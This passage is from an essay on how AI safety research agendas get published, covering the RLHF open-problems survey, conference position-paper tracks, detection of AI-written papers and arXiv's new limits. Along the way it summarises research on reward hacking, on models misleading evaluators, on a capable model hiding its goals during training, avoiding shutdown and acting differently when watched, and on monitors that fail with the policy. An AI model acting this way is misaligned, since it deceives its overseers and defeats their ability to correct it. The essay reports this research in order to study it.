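exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 0.6

which gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The reward model therefore rates A above B, and a policy that maximises reward will choose A. Yet even if B really is worthless whenever evaluators think so, its average value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times the value of A. Casper and colleagues concluded that comparisons favour a high median over a high average. Scores from 1 to 10 would capture the difference, but people find them harder to give and use them inconsistently.

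Casper and colleagues cited three studies in which evaluators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Standard methods for training a reward model treat this disagreement as noise. If 60 out of 100 people want blunt medical advice and 40 want it softened, a single reward model learns that blunt advice is better, and the policy gives blunt advice to everyone. More data wouldn't help, because the model has already learned the majority view correctly.

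Casper and colleagues also considered reward hacking a fundamental problem. They supported this partly with mathematical results, including a proof that researchers should expect reward hacking by default under mild conditions.

One tractable problem with the policy is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. A model that is 90% sure the answer is yes should say "probably" every time. Training for reward can instead push it towards the single answer that scores best. OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, the opposite of what *Unsolved Problems* had called for two years earlier.

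When the reward model and policy are trained together, the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, often ones unlike any that people have judged. Developers can collect new judgements during training, but doing so too often wastes people's time. If they wait too long, the policy starts producing outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. This happened on a small scale with the 2017 Pong agent that volleyed endlessly.

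Casper and colleagues didn't present most of these problems as new. They quoted Christiano's description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would let researchers move on to harder problems. They also took the term "scalable oversight" from *Concrete Problems* and made it a central topic two years after *Unsolved Problems* dropped it as a heading.

### Other safety measures and disclosure

Casper and colleagues argued that developers should not rely on RLHF alone, since some of its problems are fundamental. They recommended several layers of protection with different weaknesses, so that one layer catches what another misses. They acknowledged that this is difficult because many flaws of RLHF are flaws of machine learning in general. A monitoring system adds little protection if it fails on the same unusual inputs as the policy it monitors.

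They also proposed that companies using RLHF for high-stakes applications tell the public or independent auditors about:

- the data used before RLHF, how the company chose and trained its evaluators, what kind of feedback they gave, and how it checked their work;
- how the reward model handles disagreement, and how it performed in tests;
- how the policy performed in tests, including tests for dangerous abilities such as deceiving people;
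- what audits found, what risks the company expects, and how it plans to detect and correct failures after release.

The paper gives an example of why this information would be useful. Two studies had found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but nobody outside OpenAI could say why. OpenAI had described choosing evaluators who agreed with its researchers' judgements, which may have been part of the cause. A fuller account of the evaluators and their instructions would let other people investigate.

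Casper and colleagues accepted that some technical details could help people misuse AI, and suggested sharing those privately with auditors. They left precise rules to later work, so a company could disclose everything on their list, including a poor test result, and still release the model.

This part of the paper is the hardest for reviewers to check with an experiment. It makes a recommendation and supports it with arguments and comparisons to the regulation of other industries, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's control of new drugs.

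### One claim against TMLR's first question

Casper and colleagues listed "Humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well" as a fundamental problem. They ran no experiment to support this but cited several. In one, people checked summaries written by a language model and missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another, programmers overlooked security flaws in code that an AI assistant had helped them write. In a third, researchers built question-answering tasks that non-experts struggled to grade.

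This is reasonable evidence for the claim as worded. The studies cover different tasks, and their results agree. A reviewer could ask for a fourth study, but it probably wouldn't change anyone's mind.

The label "fundamental" is harder to support, because it means that no form of RLHF could solve the problem. Casper and colleagues discuss giving evaluators an AI assistant that points out errors. A person would still make the final judgement and a reward model would still learn from it, so the method would still fit the paper's definition of RLHF. If such assistants became good enough, the problem would turn out to be tractable.

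They answer that the assistant would need to be trustworthy too, so the original difficulty would reappear one level up. The argument is sensible, and no experiment could fully replace it, because a test could show that a particular assistant fails to help but not that every possible assistant would.

In a preprint footnote, *Open Problems in RLHF* calls the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "soft" and some cases marginal. TMLR allows claims to be narrowed in this way. With the footnote, labelling a problem tractable or fundamental is a judgement about whether improved methods are likely to help, and the evidence is strong enough to support that.

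The entry headed "Optimal RL agents tend to seek power" is easier to criticize. In it, Casper and colleagues cited Turner and colleagues' theorem about optimal agents, then wrote that a question-answering model trained with RLHF "would be incentivized" to steer people away from difficult topics. They cited no source for that step, and a real chatbot is far from an optimal agent, so "could" would have fit the evidence better than "would".

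Casper and colleagues also warned that models can learn to mislead their evaluators, because the reward depends on what people approve of rather than what is true. A paper published at ICLR in 2025 reported experiments in which RLHF unintentionally trained models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to hack, and that these bugs might explain much of the findings. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original conclusion.

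Micah Carroll had co-written the RLHF survey, so he was questioning evidence for one of its claims. One corrected experiment doesn't show that the claim is false. The survey's argument that RLHF rewards misleading answers whenever people can be fooled holds whether or not the models in one study had learned to exploit this. But the experimental paper had passed review at a leading conference, and its results were still less reliable than the reasoning they were meant to confirm, which is a reason not to assume that experiments are the safer kind of evidence.

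### Publication and the ICLR poster

TMLR published the survey in December 2023, about five months after the preprint appeared. It received both a Survey Certification and a Featured Certification. Three other papers published that month also have a Survey Certification, but none has a Featured Certification.

Only one word of the abstract changed between the preprint and the published version: the "multi-faceted" approach to safer AI that it recommends became "multi-layered". Casper and colleagues may have revised the body more heavily, but the published version lists the same contributions as the preprint (a survey of problems, an overview of remedies and a proposal for disclosure), and none of them is an experiment. TMLR's list links to code for many papers, but not for this one.

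The Featured Certification also earned the paper an automatic place at ICLR, which a Survey Certification alone would not have done. In October 2023, ICLR (2023) offered poster presentations at its 2024 meeting to TMLR papers with a Featured or Outstanding Certification. ICLR repeated the offer for 2025, and Casper and colleagues presented their poster that year.

For 2025, ICLR also invited some TMLR papers that lacked these certifications but were recommended by their reviewers and editors. In total, 75 TMLR papers were selected. In October 2025, TMLR joined a larger scheme that covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and introduced a separate certification for papers suitable for presentation at one of these conferences.

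This lets an agenda paper be presented at a main conference without main-track review. It appears in the same poster hall as main-track papers, but its reviewers were asked whether its claims were supported and whether anyone would want to read it. The route would be harder for an agenda on a newer subject, though. Casper and colleagues had a large literature to survey, and a subject with few published experiments would give reviewers much less to check.

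### Later agendas by large teams

In 2024 about 40 researchers, including several who had worked on the RLHF survey, released *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, which TMLR published the same year. It describes 18 challenges and lists more than 200 research questions about the scientific understanding of language models, how companies develop and deploy them, and how they affect society. The paper works more like a catalogue than a call to work on any particular problem, and a doctoral student could pick one challenge without reading about the other 17.

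*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, also appeared as a preprint in 2024, and TMLR published it in 2025. It covers the technical work that regulators and other outsiders need, such as ways to verify a developer's claims about its system. This builds on the disclosure standards in the RLHF survey, since an auditor needs a way to check whether a company's report on how it trained its evaluators is true.

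*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, including Stephen Casper and Eric Michaud from the RLHF survey and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Research Priorities* a decade earlier. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its abilities. The paper went online in January 2025, and TMLR (2025) announced its acceptance and Survey Certification that September.

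They called the paper a "forward-facing review" and described three kinds of open problem. The first is developing better concepts and tools for studying networks. The second is learning how to use those tools for particular goals, such as gaining assurance about a system's behaviour. The third is dealing with social and technical questions that affect the field and are affected by its results.

In the same week, TMLR gave a Survey Certification to a review of video generation models. Like a conventional survey, it classifies existing methods and discusses how engineers train the models and how to evaluate them. The interpretability paper also reviews existing methods, but it recommends problems that the field might prioritise. TMLR's editors gave both papers the same label, so a Survey Certification shows that they thought highly of a review, but not whether its main purpose is to organise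 past research or to direct future research.

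## 2022 to 2026: position papers at the main conferences

The RLHF survey reached ICLR through TMLR, so ICLR's own reviewers did not review it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) passed review for ICLR's main track and was published there, although its argument was about systems that did not yet exist.

### An argument in ICLR's main track

Ngo and colleagues wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work, such as writing software or running a company, at least as well as people. They assumed developers would build it the way they built the chatbots of the time, by training a large model on existing data and then fine-tuning it with RLHF.

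The argument starts from reward hacking. Human raters reward a model for getting useful results and for appearing harmless, so it can earn the most reward by using harmful methods that they don't notice. For example, a model rewarded for making money on the stock market might manipulate prices illegally. This becomes harder to prevent once the model has situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including what its supervisors look for. It could then behave well when it expected to be checked and cheat when it didn't. Penalising the cheating that people catch would partly teach the model which kinds they miss.

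A model may also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Better planning would only have made it better at collecting keys.

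Ngo and colleagues then argued that a very capable model with the wrong broad goal would probably try to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, much as Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014. They added that the model would have a reason to hide this during training, so that its developers would not correct it. Researchers had shown parts of this argument in small systems and chatbots, but the last step is a prediction, and nobody could have tested the whole sequence on an AGI in 2024.

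The paper defends this kind of reasoning in a short section on "pre-formal conjectures". It argues that researchers who wait for clean observations may get them too late, because neural networks are hard to inspect, new abilities can appear with little warning, and progress is fast. Ngo and colleagues added that they mainly contributed conceptual analysis of existing findings, "as is typical for ICLR position papers". They addressed this comment to readers of "this reviewed manuscript", so it looks like a reply to a reviewer, though they may have written it because they expected criticism.

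Ngo and colleagues did include a little measurement. In one test, they asked GPT-4 questions about the architecture and training of models like itself, and it answered 85% correctly. Earlier tests of this kind had been inconclusive. But this one measured only what GPT-4 knew when asked, and they were mainly worried about models that use such knowledge without prompting. The test would hardly have satisfied a reviewer who thought the paper needed experiments. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark, which is closer to what they predicted.

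The paper had changed a good deal since August 2022, when Ngo released the first version as a forum report and a preprint. That version described three phases of an imagined training process and argued that AGIs would probably pursue goals people don't want unless someone made a substantial effort to prevent it. The abstract of the ICLR version uses "could" instead, though parts of the introduction keep the stronger "will likely". The ICLR version is organised around properties that researchers can look for in a model, with published evidence for each, and puts its research proposals in an appendix. A later revision of the preprint added experimental evidence published up to early 2025.

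ICLR's main track can therefore accept a paper that consists mostly of argument. But one acceptance is weak evidence of how likely such papers are to be accepted, and Ngo and colleagues defended a single thesis, which gave reviewers something definite to assess.

### What ICML and NeurIPS ask for instead of experiments

ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed a year later. The first chairs of the NeurIPS track, Engelhardt and Gorman, write in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (2025) that ICML's example inspired it. Both conferences publish the accepted papers in their proceedings.

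ICML 2026 gave reviewers eight criteria for position papers. A paper should state a position on machine learning, support it with reasoning and "evidence where appropriate", and show that it matters. It should be likely to start a constructive discussion, answer credible opposing views, and identify who should do what next. It should also be clearly written and discuss the relevant literature. Reviewers don't have to agree with the position, and none of the criteria requires a baseline, an ablation or a benchmark.

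The section on opposing views, which ICML requires in the main text, serves partly as a baseline. Reviewers of a position paper want it compared with the best opposing argument, much as reviewers of the invented paper on reward hacking wanted a comparison with an older technique. ICML warns authors against strawmen for the same reason that reviewers object to weak baselines. In a position paper, however, the authors write both sides of the argument, and no score determines which is stronger.

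The NeurIPS 2026 call is more explicit about evidence. Authors can support a position with "arguments from reasoning, experimental evidence, or analysis or synthesis of literature", but claims about machine learning systems "must be grounded in appropriate technical research", and an urgent subject doesn't excuse a weak argument. An author could therefore argue from reasoning alone that conferences should reward reviewers, but would have to cite technical work, not necessarily their own, to claim that RLHF teaches models to deceive people.

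The two conferences' calls differ in other ways that affect agenda papers:

| | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2025 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title should state the position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section on opposing views | Required | If appropriate | If appropriate |
| Next steps are a review criterion | Yes | No | No |
| Call asks for views on open problems | No | Yes | No |
| Literature reviews | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |

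In 2025, NeurIPS asked prospective authors, "What are open problems that we should focus more on?" That question nearly defines an agenda paper, but NeurIPS left it out of the 2026 call. The organisers also changed how reviewers judge importance. In 2025, reviewers mainly judged whether a position was compelling and deserved more exposure. In a post about the 2026 track, NeurIPS (2026) promised more emphasis on how well authors argue a position and less on how much discussion it might cause. Authors now also have to show that their topic is worth discussing, even if they think this is obvious.

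### The first year at NeurIPS

Engelhardt and Gorman reported that 140 of the 657 submissions in 2025 (21%) were desk-rejected. People screened every submission without AI and checked each desk rejection a second time. They rejected papers if the argument was hard to understand, the format was wrong or the title didn't reflect the argument.

Engelhardt and Gorman also rejected many "semi-technical papers", which argued that everyone should use their authors' new method and offered benchmark results as evidence. They thought such papers were better judged by technical reviewers in the main track, where papers are often rejected for lacking benchmarks. Some of these papers might have done well there, but their authors had already chosen the position paper track.

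NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of the 496 position papers that remained after desk rejections and withdrawals, or about 8%, well below ICLR's rate of roughly 30%. The comparison is rough because different people submit different papers to each, but it suggests that a track without experiments was not easier to get into. The chairs said they accepted few papers so that they could give each one more attention, including new presentation formats and help with communication. They admitted that they had rejected some excellent papers because they were too specialised for a broad discussion.

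About 35% of reviewers didn't respond, so the chairs had to find emergency replacements, and decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadlines of other conferences. The chairs had also replaced authors' usual replies to reviewers with a survey, partly because they worried about authors bullying reviewers. They read the surveys before making decisions, but many authors were frustrated that they couldn't discuss changes to their papers with reviewers.

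For 2026, NeurIPS restored the discussion between authors and reviewers in its position paper track and said it would bring the track's acceptance rate closer to those of its other tracks. It also began recruiting reviewers from a pool shared with those tracks, after complaints that the first year's reviewers had been biased against technical topics. Reviewers who miss the deadline for position paper reviews can now expect to wait for the reviews of their own papers, even papers submitted to the main track. The schedule set final decisions for 24 September 2026.

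ICML has accepted more position papers. *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists 73 from that year's conference, including 12 chosen for talks.

### AI-written position papers

NeurIPS received 969 position papers in 2026, and its chairs suspected that AI had written many of them. The track's rules allow authors to use AI in their research, but only for copy-editing and similar small changes in the paper itself. In June, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it was desk-rejecting 178 papers (18.4%) for breaking these rules and had asked for proof that another 123 (12.7%) had followed them.

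The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 75%. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the submissions.

A long passage could be flagged because of a few AI-written sentences, so the chairs ran the test again with passages of about 100 words. A 6,000-word paper, for instance, would have about 60 such passages, and if Pangram flagged 55 of them the score would be 92%. They then combined the scores with other evidence:

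| Score | Other evidence | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers or another desk rejection | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or left out the declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Proof requested | 123 |

These thresholds seem cautious. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, only seven scored 90% or more with the shorter passages, so a fully AI-written paper had a fair chance of avoiding automatic rejection. The chairs also tested Pangram, with its usual longer passages, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability that took place before ChatGPT's release. All scored below 50%, which is good evidence that the detector rarely misclassifies ordinary academic prose as AI writing.

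There is less evidence about papers that people and AI wrote together. The chairs took passages from ten of the older papers and had a language model edit, rewrite or replace them. Pangram never flagged light editing, or passages in which AI had written the last fifth or less. But ten passages are too few to establish an error rate. The chairs also classed some common uses of AI, such as translating a paper into English, as borderline.

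Authors who had to supply proof needed a version history of their paper. They had to identify a draft from before they used AI, the version just after the largest AI edits, and the final text, then show that AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its work. Many people don't keep such records. The chairs answered that authors who use AI heavily should have to show that they did so responsibly, since reviewers can't tell responsible use from irresponsible use.

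A reliable detector can still support a bad policy, as Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, showed with a simple model on a Columbia University statistics blog. Suppose there are three types of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing, type B authors leave much of the thinking and writing to AI, and type C authors have their own ideas but use AI to write them up. The detector flags almost all papers by types B and C and almost none by type A, so the probability that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is approximately

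p_B / (p_B + p_C)

where p_B and p_C are the shares of each type among all authors. If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, the probability is two thirds. The conference then has to decide how bad each mistake is. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, it should reject flagged papers only when the probability is above 2/(2 + 1), which is also two thirds. The policy is then exactly on the borderline. If type C authors make up 25% instead, the probability falls to 0.62, and the conference should not reject papers on the flag alone.

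Jessica made up these shares, and nobody seems to know the real ones. A type C paper is acceptable in the model, but NeurIPS had told authors in advance that they must do the writing. Jessica worried that authors would work on avoiding phrases that sound like AI instead of thinking harder, but still thought the flood of questionable papers was a bigger threat than discouraging useful AI writing. One commenter compared the detector to a protection racket, because nervous authors have a reason to pay the company to check their papers before a conference does.

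The problem was much larger in the position track than in the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, where 2.1% of a sample of 2026 submissions scored 100% on the standard test. The chairs attributed the gap partly to the position track itself but didn't explain how. One likely reason is that a position paper needs no data, so a language model can write an entire submission from a one-line request. Requiring experiments makes careless submissions take more work, whatever the experiments prove. It doesn't prevent the problem entirely, since the share of papers scoring at least 90% in the evaluations and datasets track rose from 0.8% to 9.3% in a year.

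### What the tracks have published

Neither NeurIPS nor ICML requires experiments in position papers, but many authors include them. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) covers the 191 submissions that were publicly available with at least one complete review. Google's Gemini 3 Pro classified each paper, and a person who couldn't see the model's answers chose the same main type of claim 81% of the time.

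Yang and colleagues looked in the 191 papers for evidence such as a measurement study, a dataset, a proposed experiment or a critique of a benchmark. They found a measurement study in 46% of the papers and no such evidence in only 12.6%. Papers with more detailed evidence scored no higher at either conference, and the 24 papers without any had a mean rating of 6.5 out of 10, against 6.4 for the measurement studies. This is quite strong evidence that reviewers in these tracks apply a different standard from reviewers in the main track, whose complaints about experiments are associated with lower scores.

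Half of the papers without such evidence were accepted, compared with 57% of the measurement studies. These acceptance rates are less informative, because authors can withdraw a rejected paper before it becomes public. The sample's 73 accepted and 23 rejected ICML papers can't reflect the conference's real acceptance rate.

Yang and colleagues found that three quarters of the papers proposed changes to an existing practice, for example by criticising a benchmark, while 17% proposed a new direction for the field. They suggested that the first kind is easier to publish because reviewers can check it. A researcher can run an experiment to show that a benchmark is unreliable, but when a paper proposes that the field work on a new problem, reviewers have to judge the future of research. Young researchers may also worry that hiring committees will dismiss the second kind as speculation.

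They compared the 2025 papers with some that had changed the direction of machine learning, including *Concrete Problems*, which they called the closest of these to "a pure position paper". They argued that influential papers usually give other researchers something to build on or test, as *Concrete Problems* did with its proposed experiments. The history of the gridworlds and Safety Gym fits that argument. But their classification goes by what a paper explicitly claims, not by its later effect, so it would not have put any of the influential papers in the group that proposes new directions. A shortage of papers with that label therefore doesn't prove a shortage of papers like *Concrete Problems*, and 17% of the 2025 papers did propose a concrete experiment.

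ICML's requirement that a position be falsifiable also looks hard to enforce. Yang and colleagues found that only one of the 191 papers stated what observation would count against its position, although the classifier could infer a testable claim from every paper.

Several authors have used the tracks for AI safety. At ICML in 2025, Sanchaita Hazra and colleagues gave a talk on *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues presented *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The second paper has existential risk in its title, a subject that Hendrycks and colleagues had avoided discussing fully in *Unsolved Problems* four years earlier.

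ICML's 2026 list includes *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, by Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński. They use conceptual analysis to argue that researchers use "alignment" for several aims, and that work promoting one can set back another. Other papers on the list look more like ordinary research. In *Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data*, Nikita Marshalkin tested 14 models on three face-recognition benchmarks to support a position with legal consequences.

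### Concrete Problems as a position paper

All of these safety papers have a thesis that fits in the title, which is difficult for an agenda paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* names only a subject, and both conferences give titles of that kind as examples to avoid. A version for the position track might be called *Position: Machine Learning Researchers Should Start Experimenting on Accident Risks Now*.

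Amodei and colleagues believed that work on these problems should start now, and they could have defended that position against a researcher who thought it premature. But if the title of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had stated that position, reviewers would have judged the paper mainly on an argument it covers fairly briefly. Most of the paper's value is in the five problems, the explanation of how they differ and the experiments it suggests for each. A researcher who rejected the position could still have used the pole-balancing task.

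A narrower title would keep more of one section's technical content but leave out the other four. For example, *Position: Agents Should Be Penalized for Changing Their Environment* would suit the section on side effects, but it would commit Amodei and colleagues to an idea that they only explored. Their objections to simple penalties would become arguments against their own thesis.

*Concrete Problems* would also be too long. It has 29 pages, and NeurIPS limits position papers to nine. Even without an introduction, a nine-page version would have less than two pages for each of the five problems, and would probably have to omit either the review of earlier work or the proposed experiments.

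The NeurIPS ban on literature reviews also makes it harder to publish agendas that resemble surveys there. The literature review that earned Casper and colleagues a certification at TMLR could have led to a desk rejection at NeurIPS. They might have avoided that by arguing for a single claim, such as that companies should not rely on RLHF alone, and citing the literature as support. Most of the 23 problems would then have become evidence for that claim, and researchers would have had fewer problems to choose from.

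ICML doesn't always enforce its rule about titles. It accepted *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* in 2025 and *Spatial Fairness: Foundations, Pitfalls, and a Path Forward* in 2026. The second paper opens with the position that researchers urgently need to consider how location-based decisions can discriminate against people. It then covers gaps in existing work and proposes guidelines for future research, much as an agenda paper would.

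## 2025 and 2026: arXiv's limits on papers without new results, and a journal for alignment

Authors whose agenda didn't suit a position track could still post it on arXiv, as Amodei and colleagues did in 2016. arXiv largely ended this on 31 October 2025, when it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would consider computer science surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Authors must attach proof, and papers without it "will be likely to be rejected", according to passages of the announcement quoted by the technology news site 404 Media.

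404 Media at first suggested that arXiv had stopped accepting any computer science paper still under review, but later corrected its story. arXiv still accepts ordinary research papers before peer review, so an unreviewed experiment gets onto the site more easily than an unreviewed survey of the literature.

### Why arXiv changed its practice

arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month. It said that language models had made papers easy to write, "especially papers not introducing new research results", and that it was seeing surveys that were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". The announcement gave no measurements of how much of this text came from AI. The suspicion was reasonable, though, given how many position papers NeurIPS rejected over AI writing the following June.

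An agenda paper mostly discusses open research issues, so this complaint doesn't apply to it. Casper and colleagues, for example, listed 23 problems with RLHF and discussed which ones better methods could solve. But a moderator has to read a paper to find out whether it contains such discussion, and arXiv wanted to save its volunteers the time. The Decoder, another technology news site, reported that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks and would rely on outside reviewers instead.

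arXiv also said that, technically, the policy wasn't new. It had never listed surveys and position papers among the types it accepts. Moderators had let them in at their own discretion when such papers were rare and mostly good, and 404 Media reported that they had favoured work by known researchers.

arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists research articles, theses and book chapters as accepted. The types that arXiv typically rejects include opinion pieces and "Proposals for future research". Taken literally, "Proposals for future research" describes *Concrete Problems* better than "survey" or "position paper" does. arXiv probably means something like a grant application, in which researchers describe what they plan to do themselves, since the phrase appears in the same list as course projects and patent applications. But a moderator could still cite it to reject an agenda paper.

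arXiv left research papers on the social effects of technology alone. That probably helps few authors of agendas. A study that measured how chatbots change voters' opinions would qualify, but a list of questions that someone ought to study about chatbots and voters has no more results than a list about reward hacking.

### Which agendas could go on arXiv today

Suppose that a moderator treated each of these well-known papers as a survey or position paper:

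| Paper | First on arXiv | Known peer review | Earliest posting under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June 2016 | None | No proof to offer |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | September 2021 | None | No proof to offer |
| *Open Problems* (RLHF) | July 2023 | TMLR | December 2023 |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | August 2022 | ICLR main track | 2024 |
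| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* | January 2024 | ICLR workshop | No proof to offer |

Amodei and colleagues could argue that *Concrete Problems* is neither a survey nor a position paper, but the moderators would decide, and they would find no new results in it. Under arXiv's current limits, the paper would have needed a journal or conference in 2016, when ICML and NeurIPS had no position tracks and TMLR did not exist. Today it could go to TMLR as a survey and, if the reviewers accepted it, to arXiv a few months later. *Unsolved Problems* could take the same route, though it would have more trouble in review with claims such as the 75% figure borrowed from aircraft procurement.

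Of the three best-known agendas, only the RLHF survey would clearly qualify. Casper and colleagues could have shown arXiv their acceptance from TMLR, but it came about five months after they released the preprint. Before then, readers could have seen the survey on OpenReview, but only in an anonymous copy that fewer people would have known to look for.

Under a rule like arXiv's, Ngo and colleagues would have waited more than a year to post their paper there. The delay might have done readers some good, because the ICLR version uses more cautious wording than the 2022 preprint and cites more evidence. But it would also have kept the argument off arXiv during the months around the release of ChatGPT, when many researchers were first thinking about the subject.

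Raji and Dobbe's criticism would not meet arXiv's requirement because it was reviewed at a workshop. In a Hacker News discussion that dw64 (2025) started, a commenter quoted arXiv's statement that workshop review "is not enough", and objected that workshop reviews are often better than conference reviews. This can be true of a specialised subject, since a workshop on AI safety recruits reviewers who know the literature. But workshop reviewers may have only a few weeks, and some check little more than whether a paper suits the theme. arXiv would have to assess each workshop to find the ones that review carefully, which would use up the time it was trying to save.

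### Objections to the rule

The thread drew more than 200 comments. One commenter thought the change could mean either that language models had made surveys irrelevant or that they had put an end to a useful kind of arXiv paper. The first reading is plausible for a survey that only summarises, since a reader can now ask a model for a summary. It is less plausible for an agenda by people who have worked on a problem for years, because its readers want to know what those people think is worth doing.

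Another objection is that the rule is harder on researchers early in their careers, even though it applies to everyone and the old practice already favoured known researchers. Google and OpenAI both announced *Concrete Problems*, so it would have found readers without arXiv. A doctoral student with an equally good list has no company blog, and would have to get it into a journal or a conference's position track. The NeurIPS position track accepted few papers in 2025. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that since January 2026 new authors have also needed an endorsement from an existing arXiv author. Previously an academic email address was enough.

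Avasthi (2026), who wants preprints to spread to more disciplines, objected more broadly to arXiv's direction. In her view, advocates of open science had started "to build journals by accident" by adding filters whenever AI made them nervous. Preprint servers exist so that authors can decide when their work is ready to share, and they are most needed for work that suits no journal.

That argument is strong for agenda papers, since no conference suited them for most of the period from 2016 to 2023. arXiv answers that its moderators are volunteers, that its main purpose is to share research quickly, and that every hour moderators spend on a bibliography written by a language model delays a research paper. Neither side disputes the other's facts, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of the extra submissions. arXiv placed it on people who write papers without new results, whether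 or not they used AI.

### Two papers a month

The 2025 rule didn't stop the growth. On 1 October 2026, Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv was limiting each person, across all subjects, to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris called the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

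| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's, sometimes by weeks. In May, arXiv had threatened such authors with a one-year ban.

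Avasthi took Dietterich's statement as an argument against the cap, asking why arXiv should limit all authors if few cause the problem. A rejected submission counts towards the two, so a moderator's doubtful decision can use up half an author's monthly allowance. Someone posting the chapters of a thesis may reach the limit, while a paper mill can avoid it by changing who submits. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round the limit the same way, because it applies only to the submitter, not to co-authors. Avasthi would rather have arXiv use software to check whether a paper's methods support its claims, and let papers through quickly if they come with data, code and a record of how the authors produced them.

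That proposal would help experimenters much more than agenda writers, who have no data to attach. Agenda writers could supply earlier drafts, as NeurIPS asked authors to do when it suspected them of relying on AI, but drafts don't show whether the listed problems are worth solving.

Submissions rose again in October, the first month of the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the total at a record 42,152, up 4.4% from September. But October has an extra day, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed growth a little. One month of data isn't enough to tell, because conference deadlines also affect the totals.

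The cap hardly matters for agenda papers. A paper with 32 authors counts against only one person's limit, whereas TMLR counts a paper against every author's. Authors can also still revise posted papers, though after the fifth version they can post only one new version a week. The main risk is that an author submits an agenda as a research article and a moderator reclassifies it. The paper is then rejected but still counts as one of the author's two submissions that month.

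### Posting an agenda elsewhere

Universities can host some of the papers that arXiv now refuses. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the 2025 rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit their surveys and position papers. The researchers get a DOI for each paper, a permanent identifier that others can cite, without waiting for a reviewer. Only Stanford scholars can use the repository, so it doesn't help independent researchers.

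AI safety researchers have outlets that most computer scientists lack. MIRI released its 2014 agenda as its own technical report, and Hendrycks and Woodside published *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* as a forum post. Forums are fast and open to newcomers, but in *an alignment journal features and policies*, the founders of a new journal describe the feedback there as extremely uneven. A few popular posts get close scrutiny, while most are never reviewed by an expert, partly because universities give academics no credit for reviewing forum posts. The founders also share arXiv's low opinion of workshops, which they think filter papers poorly and give authors no formal publication to help their careers.

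### The Alignment Journal

Their remedy is a journal that covers only alignment. They first described it in *an alignment journal coming soon*, with plans to pay reviewers, credit them by name and have them write an abstract for each paper. This abstract would give later readers a record of the reviewers' judgement, which a workshop acceptance does not provide.

In 2026 the Alignment Journal named its editors and began inviting selected authors to submit. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, is on the advisory board. The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on attainable utility preservation, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI.

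The journal has three main criteria. **Correctness** means that the claims deserve belief, so proofs must be valid, arguments must be sound, and serious caveats must be prominent. **Insight** means that the paper improves the principled understanding of intelligent systems, and a better benchmark score generally doesn't count. **Value** means that the paper is currently the most useful thing for at least a few alignment researchers to read.

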